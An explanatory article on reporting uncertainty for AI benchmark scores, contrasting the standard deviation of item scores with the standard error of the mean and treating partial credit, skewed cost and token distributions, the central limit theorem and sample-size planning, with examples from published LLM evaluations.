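# Standard deviation or standard error as the uncertainty of an AI benchmark score

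## What a benchmark score is and what its uncertainty can mean

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same set to several AI systems and compare the marks. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, but those that test specialist skill tend to be short because experts have to write and check each question. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) count about 300 problems in FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, 500 in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 75 in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions.

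A benchmark result usually appears as one number, sometimes followed by a plus-or-minus sign and a second number, as in 75 ± 3. The second number expresses uncertainty, but it may be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval, and the sign does not indicate which. For the same set of answers, the largest of these can be more than ten times the smallest.

### From answers to a score

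Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. The system answers the item, and a grader checks the answer and assigns it a number, the item score. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Graders are often short programs. One example is in *Custom Scorers*, a documentation page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The model is asked for 18 × 7, and the grader takes the last number in the reply and marks it correct if it is within 1% of 126, so a reply of 125 would pass. By default, Inspect converts "partially correct" to 0.5 and "no answer" to 0. It also accepts scores such as 0.6, and it can use a second language model as the grader when no simple rule would work.

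Partial credit usually comes from a checklist. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses 615 questions, each with its own list of equally weighted criteria. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the item score is the share met, so an answer that meets six of eight criteria gets 0.75. The paper also reports a stricter score, which is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language education, weights its criteria unequally and subtracts points for undesirable behaviour, though the reported scores cannot fall below zero.

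The benchmark score is the mean of the item scores. For n items with scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ,

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

With binary scores the mean is simply the proportion of items that the system got right.

Grading mistakes directly change this average. *The Metanym Game* (2026) tested twelve models on the 198 multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond and required the chosen letter on the last line of each reply. The test at first limited replies to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often reached the limit while writing a long derivation, and 103 of its replies contained no readable answer. Counting those as wrong gave it 82 out of 198, or 41%. The model was right in 86% of the 95 readable replies, and a second attempt at the other 103 questions raised its total to 160, or 81%.

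### How far item scores lie from their mean

A system that answers 150 of 200 items correctly, on a benchmark about the size of GPQA Diamond, has a mean score of 150/200 = 0.75, or 75%. Each correct answer scores 1, which is 0.25 above the mean, and each wrong answer scores 0, which is 0.75 below it.

A measure of spread should condense these distances into one number. Averaging them as they stand is useless, because the distances above and below the mean always cancel (here 150 × 0.25 = 50 × 0.75). Statisticians therefore square each distance first. The average of the squares is the variance:

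variance = [(s₁ − mean)² + (s₂ − mean)² + … + (sₙ − mean)²] / n

In the example, the squared distances are 0.0625 for a right answer and 0.5625 for a wrong one. The sum over all 200 items is 37.5, so the variance is 37.5/200 = 0.1875.

Variance comes in squared units, which are awkward to read next to a score. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), returns to the original scale:

SD = √variance

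The square root of 0.1875 is 0.433, so the SD of the item scores is about 43 percentage points. This is the typical distance of an item score from the mean, with large distances counting more than they would in a plain average. To calculate the variance, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the sum of squared distances by n − 1, which corrects a slight tendency to underestimate the spread in the wider population of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides by n. With 200 items, the SD is 43.3 points when dividing by n and 43.4 when dividing by n − 1.

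### How far the mean itself might have moved

The 75% is also a measurement, and it could have come out differently. Another 200 items of the same kind might have given 146 right answers, or 155. If someone repeated the measurement many times, the resulting benchmark scores would have their own mean and standard deviation. That standard deviation is the standard error (SE) of the benchmark score.

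Nobody has to carry out the repetitions. If the items are independent of one another, one set of item scores is enough to estimate the result, by a formula whose proof and conditions belong with the theory of the mean:

SE = SD / √n

Dividing 43.3 by the square root of 200 (about 14.1) gives an SE of about 3.1 percentage points. The SE is smaller than the SD because a mean averages over many items, so unlucky failures on some partly offset lucky successes on others.

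*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) checks the formula with a medical example, a sample of 36 people whose blood sugar has a mean of 106 mg/dL and an SD of 30. The formula gives an SE of 30/√36 = 5. Habibzadeh then imagines repeating the study 10,000 times, with 36 new people each time, and reports that the 10,000 means have an SD of 5.01.

As a benchmark grows, the SE shrinks while the SD stays about the same. If the system gets 1,500 of 2,000 items right, the mean is still 75% and the typical item score is still as far from it, so the SD stays at 43.3 points. The SE drops to 43.3/√2,000, or about 1.0 point.

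| Items | Right answers | Mean | SD of item scores | SE of the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 75% | 43.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 500 | 375 | 75% | 43.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 43.3 points | 1.0 point |

Because of the square root, precision is expensive: halving the SE takes four times as many items.

### One set of answers, two figures

"75 ± 43" and "75 ± 3.1" describe the same 200 answers. The first gives the mean with the SD, which measures how much the individual scores vary, and the second gives it with the SE, which measures how precisely the mean is estimated. Both are calculated correctly, and anyone who knows n can convert one into the other.

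Someone about to give the system a single task may want to know how much individual outcomes vary. Three in four tasks succeed completely and the rest fail completely, which gives an SD of 43 points. A longer benchmark would estimate this spread more accurately but would not reduce it. For someone who wants to know how good the system is on average, the relevant figure is the SE, which measures how precisely the 200 items estimate the mean and shrinks as the benchmark gets longer.

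Confusing the two leads to bad inferences. A reader who takes the 43 for a standard error will think the system's true accuracy could easily be 60%, or even 40%, although 60% is almost five standard errors below the measured score. A reader who takes the 3.1 for a standard deviation of item scores will think the system performs almost equally well on every item, which is impossible when each item score is 0 or 1.

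A standard error is itself a standard deviation, but of a different quantity, so the two terms are easy to confuse. Wang gives the example of a model with an even chance of being right on each of 100 true-or-false questions, and computes that the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5. Five answers in 100 are five percentage points, so this standard deviation of the total is the SE of the benchmark score. The SD of the item scores in the same example is 50 points. Eurachem published *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty* (2015) because analysts in chemistry laboratories are often unsure whether to divide an observed standard deviation by √n. In machine learning, the University of Edinburgh's course note *Error bars* warns that papers are sometimes unclear about whether their error bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

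### What a repetition would change

The SE is defined in terms of repeating the measurement, which could mean testing the system on new items or on the same items again. Repeating the same items is informative because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently the next time.

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and aims to estimate the mean over that population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the company's summary of Miller's paper, describes the aim as measuring the underlying skill apart from the "luck of the draw". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar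 questions "generalized accuracy". The formula SD/√n gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. It overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy because it allows for variation in the choice of questions, which benchmark accuracy treats as fixed.

Most people who read a benchmark score care about more than the particular items, so generalized accuracy is the natural default. Wang mentions exceptions, such as a driving test whose questions are all public and important open problems that someone wants solved for their own sake. In these cases, it doesn't matter how the model would score on other items.

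Under either reading, the SE covers only chance variation and does not account for faulty grading. The formula gives an SE of 3.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro's first-pass score of 41% on GPQA Diamond, but the second attempt at the unreadable items raised that score by about 40 points.

### The Gaussian distribution and the two claims about it

A distribution records how often each possible value occurs. The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped, and values become rarer the farther they are from the mean. Its mean and SD determine it completely, since the height of the curve at a value x is proportional to exp(−(x − mean)² / (2 × SD²)). The share of values within a given number of SDs of the mean is therefore the same for every Gaussian distribution. About 68% lie within one SD and 95% within 1.96 SDs, which people often round to two. Weisstein points out in *68-95-99.7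 Rule* that these shares are specific to the Gaussian distribution.

Readers tend to apply the shares to any "±" they see, and so make the Gaussian assumption without stating it. That assumption can be about either of two things.

The claim may be that the item scores themselves form a bell curve around 75%. This is false for the system with 150 right answers out of 200, because 150 of its item scores are 1 and the other 50 are 0.

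The claim may instead be about the mean, that benchmark scores from many repetitions, each with its own 200 items, would form a bell curve around the system's true accuracy. This can be true even if the first claim is false. The University of Edinburgh notes give this example, in which right-or-wrong scores are not Gaussian but the average of many of them approximately is. The reason is the central limit theorem, which Bowyer and colleagues describe as holding for any distribution of the original values if the sample is large enough. Their paper is largely about benchmarks that are too small. If the claim holds for the 200 items, about 68% of repeated scores would fall within 3.1 points of the true accuracy and 95% within 1.96 × 3.1, or about 6 points. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval, here 75 ± 6, or 69% to 81%. Intervals computed this way should contain the true accuracy in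 95% of repeated measurements.

Item scores don't have to be Gaussian for an SE to be appropriate, because the SE describes the spread of the mean. A Gaussian distribution for the mean also doesn't imply that 68% of item scores lie within one SD of the 75% mean.

Software makes both figures equally easy to obtain. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the standard deviation and the standard error as separate built-in functions, and Inspect's graders typically report accuracy with the standard error. When a paper has room for only one figure after the "±", the choice depends first on whether the reader wants to know about single outcomes or about the mean. It also depends on whether the figure keeps its usual meaning on real benchmarks, where items may be few or related to one another, scores may lie close to 0% or 100%, and a system may answer the same item differently from one run to the next.

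## What the standard deviation of item scores tells a reader

The Gaussian reading of "mean ± SD" is right for some data. In Habibzadeh's blood-sugar sample, about 34 of the 36 people should have values within two SDs of the mean, from 46 to 166 mg/dL, and the measurements match this. *How Should We Report the Variation of a Study Data* (Hatam-Nahavandi, Jafari-Modrek and colleagues, 2018) describes the SD as a tool specifically for normally distributed data. That is stricter than necessary, since a bell shape is needed only for the rule that about 68% of values fall within one SD of the mean and 95% within two. Item scores seldom have that shape, so how useful an SD is depends on how the benchmark scores its items.

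### Right-or-wrong scores

Suppose a system gets a share p of the items right and every score is 0 or 1. The mean is then p. The right answers lie 1 − p above it and the wrong answers lie p below it, so

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

SD = √(p(1 − p))

The SD depends only on p, the proportion of items answered correctly, so every system that scores 90% has an SD of 30 points. Printing the SD next to the mean therefore adds no information. Reporting the SD without the mean loses information, because a score of 10% also gives an SD of 30 points.

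Because of this formula, a small SD also doesn't show that a model is consistent. When a model improves from 75% to 90%, its SD falls from 43 to 30 points, but when a model improves from 10% to 25%, its SD rises from 30 to 43.

At 90% accuracy, the band of one SD either side of the mean runs from 0.6 to 1.2. The only possible score in that band is 1, so it covers the 90% of items answered correctly, rather than the 68% it would cover in a normal distribution. A band of two SDs runs from 0.3 to 1.5 and still covers 90%.

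| Mean | SD | Band of one SD | Items within one SD | Items within two SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 points | 0.00 to 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 43.3 points | 0.32 to 1.18 | 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 30.0 points | 0.60 to 1.20 | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 9.9 points | 0.89 to 1.09 | 99% | 99% |

In general, when p is above 50%, the SD is larger than 1 − p and smaller than p, so the band includes 1 but not 0 and covers a share p of the item scores. When p is below 50%, the band includes 0 but not 1 and covers a share 1 − p. It covers the familiar 68% only when the system scores 68% or 32%.

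The SD of binary scores is useful for calculating the standard error. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles in several languages, computes the SD of the right-or-wrong puzzle scores and divides it by the square root of the number of puzzles. Its appendix also notes that one standard deviation corresponds to 68% and two to 95%, but those percentages fit only the standard error.

### Partial credit

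When items can earn anything between 0 and 1, the mean no longer fixes the SD, but it does set a ceiling. The variance equals the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the mean of the squares is at most the mean itself, and for a mean m

SD ≤ √(m(1 − m))

The SD reaches this ceiling only if every score is 0 or 1. Otherwise it can take any lower value, down to zero, and a reader can't tell which from the mean.

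Three imaginary systems are each scored on 100 items, and each has a mean of 0.6. The first system's scores form a bell curve. The second's are U-shaped, with most scores near the two ends of the scale. The third's are zero-inflated, meaning they form a normal-looking cluster plus a block of zeros, which might happen if an agent sometimes crashes and submits nothing.

| Shape | Item scores | SD | Items within one SD |
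|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | 5 at 0.3, 10 at 0.4, 20 at 0.5, 30 at 0.6, 20 at 0.7, 10 at 0.8, 5 at 0.9 | 0.14 | 70 |
| U | 30 at 0, 5 at 0.2, 10 at 0.5, 5 at 0.8, 50 at 1 | 0.45 | 70 |
| Zero-inflated | 25 at 0, 20 at 0.7, 35 at 0.8, 20 at 0.9 | 0.35 | 75 |

Here the SD distinguishes systems that the mean does not. A user who needs a passable draft every time would want the system with bell-shaped scores, while one who can check the answers and throw away the bad ones would probably want the system with U-shaped scores, since half its answers are perfect.

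The SD gives only a hint of the shape, though. A system that scores 0.25 on half the items and 0.95 on the other half has the same mean (0.6) and SD (0.35) as the zero-inflated system, but it never scores zero. Counting the items within one SD doesn't help much either, because the bell-shaped and U-shaped systems both have 70. Those 70 scores are within 0.1 of the mean in the bell-shaped system, whereas the one-SD band in the U-shaped system runs from 0.15 to above 1 and includes all 50 perfect answers.

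Published partial-credit scores show the same variety. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, on 16 image-analysis tasks taken from published biology studies. Each task score is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agent's output agrees with the study's own result, averaged over three runs. The paper states that the number after ± is the SD across tasks, which papers often leave unclear. The highest mean score is 0.65 ± 0.27, for GPT-5.6 Sol working through Claude Code. If every task had scored either 0 or 1, the SD at that mean would be 0.48, so much of the credit must have been partial.

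Two of the weaker configurations have almost the same mean but different SDs. Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code has 0.52 ± 0.31, and GLM-5.1 in DeepSeek Harness, another program for running models as agents, has 0.51 ± 0.22. Kimi's SD is larger because more of its task scores were far from the mean. It scored 0.84 or more on four tasks and 0.17 or less on four others, leaving only 8 of 16 within one SD of its mean. GLM had one task that high and two that low, with 12 of 16 within one SD. Some of Kimi's low scores probably come from the 7 of its 48 runs that ended without an output file, which count as zero. GLM had 3 such runs. An SD from 16 tasks is a rough estimate, so the difference between the two SDs is only suggestive.

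When scores include partial credit, the binary formula gives the largest SD possible for their mean, not their actual SD. Miller found this error in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which used the formula for fractional scores such as F1, a measure that gives partial credit for an incomplete answer. For the system with bell-shaped scores above, the formula gives 0.49 when the SD is 0.14, so a standard error based on it would be more than three times the correct size.

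### Cost, tokens and time

Many evaluations of agents now report what each task cost, how many tokens it used or how long it took. These quantities cannot fall below zero and have no natural upper limit. They tend to be low for most tasks and very high for a few, so their distributions are right-skewed, meaning they have a long tail on the right.

The lognormal distribution is a convenient model. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is Gaussian, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

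median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

SD = mean × √(exp(σ²) − 1)

If the cost of a task in dollars is lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the median task costs $1.00, the mean is $1.65 and the SD is $2.16. One SD around the mean gives a band from −$0.51 to $3.81. No task has a negative cost, so the lower limit excludes nothing. The logarithm of the cost is Gaussian with mean 0 and SD 1, and the logarithm of 3.81 is about 1.34, so 91% of the tasks fall inside the band and the other 9% all cost more than $3.81.

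The band of two SDs covers 96% of tasks, close to the 95% expected from a Gaussian distribution. But all the tasks outside the band are on the expensive side, whereas a Gaussian would put half on each side. The mean is also a poor guide to the cost of a typical task, as 69% of tasks cost less than the mean of $1.65. The most expensive tenth of tasks account for 39% of all spending.

*Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* offers a check that needs only the reported mean and SD. If the mean minus two SDs is below zero for a quantity that cannot be negative, the symmetric description is misleading. The example clearly fails, with a lower limit of −$2.67. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a mildly skewed distribution can also pass.

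Real token counts can be just as lopsided. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares the tokens an agent uses with and without a "skill", a package of instructions for a type of work. Over its 49 tasks, the mean ratio of tokens with the skill to tokens without it is 1.91, but the median is 1.09, so the skill made little difference on a typical task. One task used 22.24 times as many tokens with the skill. That task alone adds (22.24 − 1.91)²/49, or about 8.4, to the variance, so the SD is at least 2.9. Reporting mean ± SD would give a range starting at about −1 or lower, although the ratio cannot be negative.

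Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. The problem with the highest average token use took about 7 million more tokens than the one with the lowest. Part of the reason is that the agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. The runs that used the most tokens also viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The paper plots each problem's mean with a bar of one SD, taken across runs and models together, and the bars are longest for the problems with the highest means. When the spread grows with the mean, a single SD for all 500 problems would be too large for problems with low means and too small for those with high means.

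The skew is sometimes weaker. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a rerun of a cybersecurity benchmark with 50 tasks, the median model wrote 3.2 times as much on the 90th-percentile task as on the 10th-percentile task. In the dollar example that ratio is 13. Under a lognormal distribution with σ of about 0.45, which matches the 3.2 ratio, the longest tenth of tasks would produce 20% of the output; the paper reports 22%. With that much skew, about 75% of tasks would lie within one SD of the mean, so the Gaussian figure of 68% would be only somewhat off. A reader therefore can't tell how wrong the 68% will be just from knowing that a number is a token count.

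### What holds for any distribution

Chebyshev's inequality says that at most 1/k² of the values can lie k or more SDs from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. To see why, suppose a share q of the values lie at least k SDs from the mean. Each has a squared distance of at least k² × SD², so together they add at least q × k² × SD² to the variance. The variance is SD², so q cannot exceed 1/k².

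Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 75% of the values are less than two SDs from the mean. For three SDs, the guaranteed share is about 89%. The inequality guarantees nothing for the band that people most often print, which extends one SD on each side of the mean. A band guaranteed to contain 95% of the values would have to extend 4.5 SDs on each side, compared with 1.96 for a Gaussian distribution.

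These guarantees are loose because they have to cover the worst case. In one such case, a system gets half credit on 75% of the items, zero on 12.5% and full marks on 12.5%. The mean is 0.5, the SD is 0.25, and exactly a quarter of the items lie two SDs from the mean. Most distributions are far from this extreme. In the dollar example, the inequality allows up to 25% of tasks to cost $5.97 or more, and a one-sided version allows up to 20%, but the true share is under 4%.

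For scores between 0 and 1, the inequality is loose and often useless. If a system is scored as pass or fail and averages between 20% and 80%, the range within two SDs of its mean covers the whole scale, so it excludes no possible score. The inequality is more helpful for costs, which have no upper limit. But applying it to the next task requires the SD of the whole population of tasks, and a small benchmark may not include any of the rare, very expensive tasks that account for much of that SD.

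### Quantiles, histograms and logarithms

The usual advice is to avoid the mean and SD when data are skewed. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* recommends looking at the distribution first and, if it is skewed, reporting the median with the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the values. In the dollar example, the median is $1.00 and the interquartile range is $0.51 to $1.96.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends the median and the 95th percentile for completion times and defines both as quantiles. With N times sorted in ascending order, the q-quantile is the time in position qN, rounded up. For 200 tasks, the 95th percentile is the 190th time. For 16 tasks, it is the 16th, the slowest, so high percentiles need a fairly large benchmark.

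Quantiles show the asymmetry that "±" removes. In the dollar example, the 10th percentile is $0.28 and the 90th is $3.60, which is much farther from the median. Quantiles are also less affected by time limits. BIABench stopped its agents after at most four hours, so how long the stopped runs would have taken is unknown. The mean and SD would depend on the limit, but the median stays the same as long as fewer than half the runs reach the limit. Pan and colleagues report medians for time and tokens because of this tail.

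The advice to abandon the mean goes too far for costs, because multiplying the mean by the number of tasks gives the total. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cost of $7.51 per task for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 153 everyday online tasks, or about $1,150 for the whole benchmark. Using the median instead would usually give too small a budget when costs are right-skewed. An evaluation that reports costs should probably give the mean for estimating the total and a few quantiles for the costs of individual tasks.

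A histogram takes up more space than an SD, but it shows the whole shape of the distribution by counting the items in each range of values. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, points out that SD bars are symmetrical by definition, so they cannot show asymmetry in the data. He prefers to display variability by plotting the raw data, and accepts a frequency distribution, a box plot or the mean and SD where the raw data would clutter the graph. *OckBench* (2025) uses histograms to show how many tokens models use on each mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 use relatively few tokens on most problems, while Kimi K2.6 has a heavy tail of long answers.

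Summary numbers can hide the fact that a distribution has two peaks. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) plots the lengths of many answers to a single problem. For two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini-instruct, the lengths follow a gamma distribution, which has one peak and a right tail. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they have two peaks. The paper cites research that attributes such a pattern to a model sometimes recalling a memorised solution and sometimes working the problem out. If so, the mean length falls between the typical lengths of these two kinds of answer and may not be typical of either.

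For partial credit, two counts often do the work of a histogram: the share of items at zero and the share with full marks. They also make the mean easier to interpret. If the mean is m and a share a of the items have full marks, the average on all other items is

(m − a) / (1 − a)

In the U-shaped example this is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2, so the system does badly on the items it does not answer perfectly. The calculation needs the share of complete answers as well as the mean, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* reports both. The mean alone does not show how well a system does on the tasks it fails. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 133 phone tasks, reports that Claude Opus met 81% of the criteria per task on average, and interprets such averages to mean that leading agents meet most of the criteria even on tasks they fail. An agent with this average that passed 60%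 of the tasks completely would average 53% on the rest, but one that passed 70% would average only 37%.

For times and costs, a logarithmic scale can restore the bell shape. In the dollar example the logarithms are exactly Gaussian, so 68% of them lie between −1 and 1. This means that 68% of the costs lie between $0.37 and $2.72, which are the median divided and multiplied by 2.72. The range is given as the median "times or divided by" a factor instead of "plus or minus" an amount, so its limits can never be negative.

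Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) used this kind of measure in *AgentTime*, where they asked agents to work for periods ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Because a ten-minute error would be huge for the shortest request but trivial for the longest, they measured the factor by which each run missed its request and took the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts back. The result was 2.86 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1.18 for GPT-6 Astra. The factor does not show whether a run stopped early or ran late, but the paper reports separately that 55% of Fable's runs were early and 41% were late. This method cannot be used on item scores that include zeros, because zero has no logarithm.

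### When the standard deviation is the right figure

The SD describes spread best when items earn partial credit and their scores form a single hump well away from 0 and 1. In that case it adds information to the mean, and roughly 68% of item scores fall within one SD of the mean. If many items score 0 or 1, the share of items at each of those scores is more informative. For binary scores, the mean already determines the whole distribution, so the SD adds no information.

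The SD also measures how well the mean predicts a single future outcome. Someone who guesses the mean for every new task will be wrong by varying amounts, and the square root of the average squared error will be the SD, whatever the shape of the distribution. Strictly, the mean is itself an estimate from n items, which raises the error to

SD × √(1 + 1/n)

With 200 items and an SD of 43.3 points, the standard error for predicting the score on one new item is 43.4 points, so more items would hardly reduce it. Turning this figure into a range for the next task requires knowing the shape of the score distribution. It is clearer to state a 75% chance of success for a binary score and the 95th percentile for a cost.

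Planning the size of a benchmark needs the SD even when nobody would print it. Miller recommends a power analysis before an evaluation, a calculation of whether it has enough items to detect a difference of the size that interests the researcher. The spread of the item scores, usually estimated from a pilot run, is one of the inputs. In the simplest version the researcher chooses a target for the standard error and turns the formula SE = SD/√n around:

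n = (SD / target SE)²

To reach a standard error of 2 points, a benchmark needs 53 items for the system with bell-shaped scores and a mean of 0.6, 310 for the zero-inflated one and 498 for the U-shaped one. A researcher who knew only the mean of 0.6 would have to assume the largest SD that mean allows and plan for 600 items.

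## The standard error of the mean score and when it is Gaussian

The planning formula works because the variances of independent quantities add up. To see this for two items, let d₁ and d₂ be the distances of their scores from the system's true mean. The squared distance of the total is

(d₁ + d₂)² = d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂

Over many repetitions, d₁² and d₂² average to the variances of the two items. The product d₁d₂ averages to zero if the items are independent, because a high score on one item then makes a high score on the other neither more nor less likely. The same happens with n items, so if each has variance σ², the total has variance nσ². The benchmark score is the total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². Therefore

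variance of the mean = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

SE = σ / √n

On a two-item benchmark, a system with a true accuracy of 75% scores 1 with probability 9/16, 0.5 with probability 6/16 and 0 with probability 1/16. The variance of that score is (9/16) × 0.25² + (6/16) × 0.25² + (1/16) × 0.75² = 0.09375, which is half the single-item variance of 0.1875.

The derivation assumes that the item scores are independent, but not that they are Gaussian or that there are many of them. If two items are nearly the same question, a system tends to get both right or both wrong, so d₁d₂ averages to more than zero and the formula underestimates the SE. The formula also contains the true σ, which is unknown. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, a reported SE is therefore an approximation that uses the SD of the observed scores in place of σ.

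### The central limit theorem

The SE gives the width of the distribution of repeated benchmark scores but not its shape. The shape comes from the central limit theorem. Draper and Guo (2021), in *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem*, state it for independent values from one distribution, whose variance must be finite and greater than zero. As n grows, the distribution of

(mean − true mean) / (σ / √n)

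approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and SD 1. There is no condition on the shape of the original distribution. Middling totals become common simply because they can arise in so many ways. With 100 right-or-wrong items, there is one way to get all of them right but about 10²⁹ ways to get exactly 50 right.

Abraham de Moivre first derived the Gaussian approximation in the 1730s, for right-or-wrong scores, and Pierre Simon de Laplace extended it to discrete distributions in general in 1810. Draper and Guo compare de Moivre's approximation with exact probabilities for 100 trials with an even chance of success, which is also Wang's example of a model guessing on true-or-false questions. The SE is 5 points. The exact probability of a score within 5 points of 50% is 72.9%, compared with 68.3% under the Gaussian curve. Most of the difference arises because the score can only be a whole number of points,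 and it is exactly 50 in 8% of repetitions. Widening the band to run from 44.5 to 55.5 allows for these whole-point steps and raises the Gaussian figure to 72.9% as well.

Benchmark items differ in difficulty, so their scores may not all have the same distribution. In a later version of the theorem, Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg proved that the total of many independent values is approximately Gaussian even if their means and variances differ, provided that large deviations of individual values contribute a vanishing share of the total variance. Scores between 0 and 1 meet this condition if the total variance grows without limit as items are added, because no score can be more than 1 away from its own mean, and that becomes tiny next to the SD of the total.

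All of this describes a limit. How many items are enough depends largely on how lopsided the item scores are.

### How fast skewness fades

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the SD. A Gaussian has a skewness of 0. A long right tail usually makes the skewness positive, and a long left tail usually makes it negative.

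Average cubed distances add up for independent items, just as variances do. If one item has an average cubed distance of c, the total of n items has nc, while its SD is σ√n. So

skewness of the mean = nc / (σ√n)³ = (c / σ³) / √n = item skewness / √n

For binary scores with a share p right, the average cubed distance is p(1 − p)³ − (1 − p)p³, which simplifies to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Dividing by the cube of the SD gives

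item skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

The task costs in the dollar example are lognormal with σ = 1 on the logarithmic scale, so their skewness is (e + 2) × √(e − 1), or about 6.2.

| Item scores | Skewness of one item | Mean of 50 items | Mean of 200 items | Mean of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, 50% right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary, 75% right | −1.15 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Binary, 90% right | −2.67 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
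| Binary, 98% right | −6.86 | −0.97 | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| Lognormal cost | 6.18 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

At 75% accuracy, the distribution of the mean score is nearly symmetric with as few as 50 items, although the distribution of individual item scores is far from Gaussian. At 98% accuracy, the mean of 50 items has a skewed distribution because its SE is 2.0 points, which puts a perfect score about one SE above the true accuracy. The system gets all 50 items right in 36% of repetitions, and a Gaussian with the same mean and SE would put about 16% of scores above 100%. With 1,000 items at the same accuracy, the SE is 0.44 points and a perfect score is 4.5 SEs above the true accuracy.

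A formula that Draper and Guo take from Francis Edgeworth's work of 1907 turns skewness into an error in probability. Let g be the skewness of the mean and φ(z) the height of the standard Gaussian curve at z. For a continuous quantity such as cost, the chance that the mean falls less than z SEs above the true value is approximately the Gaussian chance minus

g × (z² − 1) × φ(z) / 6

This correction is zero at one SE on either side of the true mean, so the 68% band stays fairly accurate under moderate skewness. Farther out, the Gaussian curve has errors in each tail, but they tend to cancel when the two tails are added together. For the mean cost of 200 lognormal tasks, about 3.7% of repeated means are more than 1.96 SEs too high and about 1.3% are more than 1.96 SEs too low, where the Gaussian curve has 2.5% on each side. The error is largest at the centre, where about 53% of repeated means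 fall below the true mean instead of 50%. By the same formula, an evaluation would need about 1,700 tasks for the Gaussian curve to give every such probability to within one percentage point.

Those figures assume that σ is known. Estimating it from the same tasks makes the intervals much less accurate, because a sample that misses the rare expensive tasks has both a low mean and a low SD, so its interval is centred too low and is also too narrow. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), Hesterberg considers exponential data, which have a skewness of 2, and intervals based on Student's t, which use a slightly larger multiplier than 1.96 to allow for the estimated SD. He finds that it takes at least 5,000 observations for the error rate on each side to be within 10% of its intended value. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) cites a figure of 4,815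 from his later work. The number needed grows roughly with the square of the skewness, so the lognormal costs would need nearly 50,000 tasks.

That is a demanding standard, and few readers of a cost table care whether an error rate is 2.5% or 3%. But a researcher who reports a mean cost from 50 tasks with a symmetric interval should expect the true mean to lie above the interval much more often than below it.

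### Infinite variance and dominant items

Scores between 0 and 1 always have a finite variance, at most 0.25. Costs, times and token counts have no fixed upper limit, and the University of Edinburgh notes advise anyone averaging an unbounded quantity to consider whether its variance is likely to be finite and possible to estimate.

Suppose every task costs at least $1 and the share of tasks costing more than x dollars is 1/x^1.5. The mean cost is $3, but the variance is infinite. Software will still report an SE, since any finite set of costs has an SD. But that SD doesn't converge as tasks are added, and it tends to rise because larger samples include more extreme costs. The error of the mean shrinks with the cube root of n rather than the square root, so halving it takes eight times as many tasks. The distribution of the mean across repeated samples keeps a long right tail however many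 tasks each sample contains.

A spending limit makes the variance finite, as the central limit theorem requires, but the mean may still be far from Gaussian at realistic sample sizes. One of the 49 tasks in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* had a ratio of 22.24, which alone raised the mean ratio from about 1.5 to 1.9. If one task in 49 is like this in general, a new set of 49 tasks would contain none of them 36% of the time, one 37% of the time and two or more otherwise. The mean would centre on about 1.5 with none, 1.9 with one and 2.3 with two, so "1.9 ± SE" would describe its distribution badly.

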